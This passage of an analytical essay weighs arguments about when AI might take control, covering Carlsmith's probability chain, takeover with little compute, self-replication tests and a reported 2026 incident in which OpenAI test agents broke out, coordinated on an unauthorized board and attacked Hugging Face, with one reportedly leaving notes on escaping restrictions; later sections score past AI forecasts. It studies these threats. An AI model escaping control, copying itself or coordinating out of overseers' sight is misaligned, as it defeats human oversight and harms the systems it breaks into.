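The best-known sceptical argument concerns access to resources. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as prehistoric ones but far more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern people are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors.

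A very intelligent system doesn't automatically have power over anything. Somebody has to connect it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons, or fail to keep it away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want developers and governments to focus on limiting what AI systems can reach. They recommend methods engineers already use for other technology, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access its job requires. They consider this a better defence than trying to guarantee that a system has good aims.

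Karnofsky would reply that people will hand over power because they gain from it. A company that lets its AI act without asking permission each time will move faster than one that doesn't, and the laboratories have already started doing this. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this argument; they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be worth deploying, and they also want regulation. Their expectation is plausible for systems that fail often and visibly, but it is less reassuring about a system that does excellent work for years, because its owners would have good reason to relax the controls. In Karnofsky's scenario, dangerous systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity.

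Capable systems might also get power that nobody granted them. A system that is good at finding security holes can enter machines it has no permission to use, and a persuasive one can get people to act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a forecaster can't infer control from intelligence alone. Whether limits on access will hold against systems that are good at getting around them depends on security, which growth curves for compute don't measure.

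### Multiplying the conditions

Carlsmith, who made the brain estimate, assigned probabilities to a chain of such conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. Each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and hacking, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power.

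| Condition, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
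| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and by 2022 had raised it to more than 10%.

A compute threshold can at best establish the first row, that such systems are feasible, while takeover is the fifth. If we take the first row as certain, Carlsmith's original figures for the other four multiply to an 8% chance of takeover. This result is very sensitive to the inputs, and putting 90% in each of those four rows raises it to 66%.

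Critics say that chains like this understate risk. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100%. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump an even chance of clearing each one.

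One problem is that the stages share causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, two conditions are each 90% likely, and if it isn't, each is 10% likely. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 25%. But the probability that both hold is 41%, because if the first holds, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the probability of the second to 82%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they account for this, but few people can make such adjustments reliably in their heads.

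Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to breaking takeover, rather than survival, into a series of required steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that survival requires many things to go right. If it required six things, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have a 26% chance of surviving. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to machine control, in which systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. It leaves out a gradual handover and people deliberately putting machines in charge.

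These are good reasons to distrust 5% as an estimate of the total risk, but they don't show that passing a compute threshold would put machines in control. Soares's conclusion also depends on assumptions about what AI systems will want and how well people will respond, and he is much more pessimistic about both.

### Takeover with far less compute

The threshold could also fail in the other direction, if a system gained control with much less compute than humanity's. Karnofsky's argument implies this, because his 300 million copies, at 10^14 FLOP/s each, would together use well under a tenth of the compute that all human brains would need at the same rate per brain.

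Small groups have taken over much larger societies. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor, and within a few years Spain controlled most of an empire of perhaps ten million people. Kokotajlo used this and two similar conquests in a 2020 essay to argue that a modest advantage in technology and experience can be enough for such a takeover. The Spaniards also had local allies and arrived after an epidemic and a civil war, so they owed much of their success to the Incas' weakness. A society already in trouble might be similarly vulnerable to a small number of AI systems.

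A million copies running at 10^14 FLOP/s each need 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The Colossus 2 site alone has fifteen times that. The worked example's threshold for all of humanity, 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, is 80,000 times higher. At one doubling every 7 months, growing that much takes nine and a half years. If a million copies of the right system were enough, the hardware for a takeover would have existed since about 2022, and a government would be wrong to expect safety until parity in 2031.

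Nobody knows whether a thousand copies of an AI system, or even a million, would be enough to take control. The number needed depends on the method. Outproducing the human economy would take an enormous number of copies, while disabling other people's computers and weapons might take very few.

Keeping the number of AIs low isn't a complete defence either. Karnofsky considers a world that allows human-level AI only a tiny share of its computing power, which he describes, borrowing from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single escaped system could rent or break into idle servers and use them to run more copies of itself. The more computing power is installed, the farther and faster it could spread. The danger therefore rises gradually as hardware accumulates, with no sudden jump when total computing power passes that of human brains.

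### Self-replication and the attack on Hugging Face

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published evidence on the first stages of that scenario. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the best models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests cover simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet. The institute judged that the models it tested were still unlikely to manage this in real conditions, but newer models may do better.

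The results show what models can do when asked, but not whether one would try on its own. A program can also spread widely without controlling anything except the machines it runs on. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and some stayed infected for years, but it never gained control of any institution. An AI system that copied itself could do much more than a worm, but it would still have to gain power after securing its survival.

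The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is better evidence about what AI systems do unprompted. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

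The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reported that the models had "escaped human control during a security test". This is a fair description of those days. The agents had usable abilities, gained access that nobody had given them, and cooperated on a scale that makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination easier to believe, even though some 500 of them didn't take part. The number of agents was negligible compared with any of the populations in the forecasts. The episode also counts against relying on limits to access, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, unless developers can make those limits much stronger.

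METR found, however, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. That aim is much narrower than trying to govern, although a system can do serious harm in pursuit of a small goal. NDTV also mentions a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that an OpenAI agent left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape its restrictions. If that report is accurate, the notes are closer to a lasting aim than anything METR described.

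People were slow to respond to the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. For about a week, the company running the agents didn't know what they had done. A system trying to keep power could have used that week to hide copies of itself or find allies. It would then have had to keep them while OpenAI, other companies and governments were all looking for it, which the agents at Hugging Face never had to do.

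## How have earlier dated predictions turned out?

The dates Musk and others have given for machines taking control are still in the future. But people have been forecasting from doubling times for more than a century, and some of their dates for intelligent machines have passed.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a prediction by the American historian Henry Adams, who estimated that world coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He extended that rate to technology and then to thought itself, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown nearly 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew only about twelvefold. As with von Foerster's population curve, the pattern held long enough to seem like a law before the doubling time lengthened.

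### Hardware and capability, scored separately

Later forecasters mostly based their predictions on computers. Their predictions need separate scores for when the expected machine arrived and what it could do, because a machine can arrive on time and still not do what the forecaster expected.

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers with roughly 10^9 bits of storage would be able to fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute imitation game, now called the Turing test. Ordinary home computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program came close. Chatbots passed Turing's 30% mark more than twenty years late, using thousands of times the memory he had allowed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people talking for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a human took the model for the human 73% of the time.

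In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected it within a few decades. Writers usually cite his date as 1993, give or take ten years, but no such machine had appeared by 2003.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence from the steady improvement of hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that it would arrive within thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also warned that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, and that thinking machines might not be possible until hardware was substantially more powerful than a human brain. As he expected, it did not arrive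 before 2005, and the 2030 date has not yet passed.

Nick Bostrom made a case in 1998 for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. He estimated that human-level intelligence would require between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10^14 in 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 in 2018. Both hardware forecasts were right, but neither machine produced human-level intelligence.

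In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls how his forecasts changed. In 1974 he estimated that a brain did about 10^12 operations a second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about twenty years with the sort of effort that weapons laboratories made. Nobody spent the money, so these early forecasts were never fairly tested. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised the brain estimate to 10^13 and relied on ordinary price declines instead. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By 2004 Virginia Tech had built a machine that fast from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could match it.

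Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2023. Nvidia's fastest gaming card of late 2022 cost $1,600, or about $1,000 in 2001 money, and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 calculations a second at standard precision. It was about 240 times slower than he forecast, a shortfall of about eight doublings. The gap narrows to about thirtyfold if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use. Kurzweil had assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, but it didn't.

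Kurzweil's better-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Whether that has already happened depends on the test. GPT-4.5's five-minute conversations would satisfy Turing's original forecast, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews and stays open until the end of 2029. More generally, Open Philanthropy complained in a 2016 review that forecasts of human-level AI rarely define the ability they predict.

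| Forecast | Basis | Predicted | Hardware | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | Generations of computers | Ultraintelligent machine around 1993 | Not scored | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing per dollar | 10^13 operations/s in a supercomputer by 2010, in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Early on both | No humanlike machine by 2010 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware trend | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Not scored | Open |
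| Moravec, 1998 | Computing per dollar | 10^14 instructions/s in cheap machines in the 2020s | On time, using graphics chips | Partial |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Moore's law | 10^14 by 2008, 10^17 by 2024; superhuman AI by about 2033 | On time | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and later | Computing per dollar | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 in 2023; Turing test by 2029 | Missed by a factor of 30 to 240 | Short test passed, long test open |
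| AI 2027, published 2025 | Compute, task horizons, judgement | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence, during 2027 | Mostly on pace in 2025 | Behind pace in 2025 |

### Moravec's cheap machine

Moravec's 1998 forecast is the clearest test of what happens when hardware reaches an estimate of the brain's computing power. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025, does about 10^14 operations a second at standard precision. It launched at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money.

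Moravec got this right partly by allowing for a slowdown. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he wrote that personal computers were 100,000 times too weak, a gap of 16.6 doublings. Computing per dollar had been doubling every year, which would have closed the gap by 2020, but he allowed 20 to 30 years. Spread over the 22 years to 2025, 16.6 doublings come to one every 16 months.

The forecast holds only if graphics chips count. The main processor in a good desktop computer executes a few hundred billion general instructions a second, several hundred times short of the target. This issue came up at the time in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in the exchange that begins with Hanson (1998). Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, objected that Moravec had assumed a general-purpose computer when special hardware might reach the target sooner. Moravec named graphics chips, which later became the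 basis of modern AI, as an example of such hardware, but thought their advantage might be fleeting.

Nothing notable happened when the card went on sale. Nvidia's $10,000 V100 had reached the same speed in 2017, though only in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use. People had bought thousands of them without getting a human-level machine. By 2025, however, an owner of the new card could download a language model that could hold a conversation, translate, and write working programs faster than a person can type, though it couldn't do most people's jobs or tidy a room.

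Even these abilities depended on much larger computers elsewhere, as Moravec had foreseen. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and copy the results into many cheaper machines. A computer 1,000 times as fast as the card would take about three years to do 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a good model of the size the card can run, and 160 years to train Grok 4.

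The economist Robin Hanson questioned in 1998 whether AI was short of computing speed at all. Moravec's evidence came from fields like chess and image analysis, where progress had followed hardware. Many researchers avoided those fields because they thought speed was the bottleneck there, and worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Hanson saw no reason for faster machines to help with those problems. Moravec maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". Later developments fit parts of both views. Programs did lack knowledge, and developers supplied it by training them on enormous amounts of text, which took far more computing power than anyone had in 1998.

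Moravec illustrated his reasoning with a model in which 1,000 researchers each had a workstation costing $100,000 a year. In the model, full AI came in year 20, around 2017, once a workstation reached 10^14 instructions a second. By then, that speed was actually available in lower-precision arithmetic for a tenth of the price. Full AI also depended on the researchers making all the necessary discoveries in time, and the model could not be used to estimate how long that would take.

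Robots lagged further behind. In 2003 Moravec hoped that "universal robots" with 10,000 MIPS, programmable for almost any simple chore, might exist by 2020. Ordinary phones exceeded that speed (10^10 instructions a second) well before 2020, but nobody was selling such a robot that year. A narrower prediction came true. He expected that within ten years there would be affordable vacuum cleaners that learned their way around a home, and shops were selling them by about 2010.

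### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027* can be tested differently because the AI Futures Project predicted many intermediate steps in it and later checked them. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
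| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench miss may reflect flaws in the benchmark as much as the limits of the models. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%.

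The choice of comparison also matters for time horizons. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error. A reader who relied on the graph would conclude that the forecast was much too fast.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories before combining them. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but nearly half of them concern compute, which the group considered less informative than capability. Averaging by category first is a reasonable choice, and it gave the predictions a worse score.

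In the scenario, published in April 2025, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. The group also expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for that gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

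The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had already changed. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

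Since then, revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The AI Futures Project model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but the tasks in METR's January set are far too short to check this.

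### Forecasts that were too slow

Kokotajlo made an earlier set of predictions in a 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Several came true years early. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 (he predicted 2025), and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 (he predicted mid-2024). But the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

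Large groups of experts have made bigger errors in the same direction. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so in 2022. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged that the median expert on its regular panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

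Survey estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have changed abruptly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys taken one year apart. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. None of these dates has arrived, so we can't say which survey was closer, but they can't both have been accurate. Rewording a question about the same ability can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

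Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI. In a survey taken at the end of 2024, respondents predicted that the best SWE-bench score a year later would be 88%, and it was 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Cotra, who took part, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Individual enthusiasts did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* includes two predictions that turned out to be wrong. A programmer was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AI would match him at proving theorems by the end of 2025, and a commentator gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

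Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well might not be good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by many years about that date, because one of them thinks the benchmarks are a poor measure of real work.

### Always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this against 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One proposed explanation is that a date about twenty years off is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too distant for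 anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during their career.

But their comparison of experts with non-experts contained an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong recalculated the results with people sorted by field. Of researchers working on general AI, 54% had predicted it within 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else.

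The predictions therefore still cluster, but self-interest needn't be the cause. People who think AI is a century away have little reason to announce a date, so public predictions will include too many early ones. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s correctly expected human-level AI to take more than forty years, but far fewer people remember them than remember Good.

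Musk's forecasts are a clearer example than most of predicted dates moving later as time passes. In 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. In January 2026 he said it could happen that year. His date for AI surpassing all humans together has stayed roughly five years away for more than two years, since the spring of 2024.

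A related claim, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them. Pattie Maes of MIT reportedly compared the dates her colleagues predicted for copying a mind into a computer with the years they would turn seventy, and found that the two matched. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions of human-level AI, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts then found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. Only about half of the predictions that Sotala checked fit even the weaker claim that people expect AI within their own lifetimes. The law might still hold for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly.

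### Learning from a short record

Most of the important dates haven't arrived. Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, Vinge's range ends in 2030, and Bostrom's first third of the century runs to about 2033. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that computers would keep getting faster and cheaper, so their correct hardware dates are closer to one success than to several. Those dates do support extrapolating hardware trends for two or three decades with a generous margin, which is much less than Kurzweil attempted.

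The delay between hardware and capability was more than twenty years for Turing's test. For Moravec's 1988 figure, it has lasted 22 years so far, counting from the Virginia Tech machine. Two cases are too few to predict the next delay. The capability could even arrive before hardware reaches the brain estimate, if an efficient program needs less computing than that estimate suggests.

The record so far provides little evidence about which takeover forecasts to trust. Suppose that in 2016 one forecaster gave a 2% chance of takeover within ten years and another gave 20%. Since it didn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster, but only by 98 to 80. Someone who had trusted them equally should now place 55% of their trust in the first. Checking intermediate predictions, as has been done for AI 2027, gives more information about how fast capabilities are growing. It would also help to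 have forecasters predict specific losses of control, such as an AI system keeping access to outside computers for a month after its developer tries to remove it. Those predictions could fail or succeed before anything irreversible happened. Predicted takeover dates can't provide that check, because as long as people are free to check them, every date will either have passed without a takeover or still be in the future.
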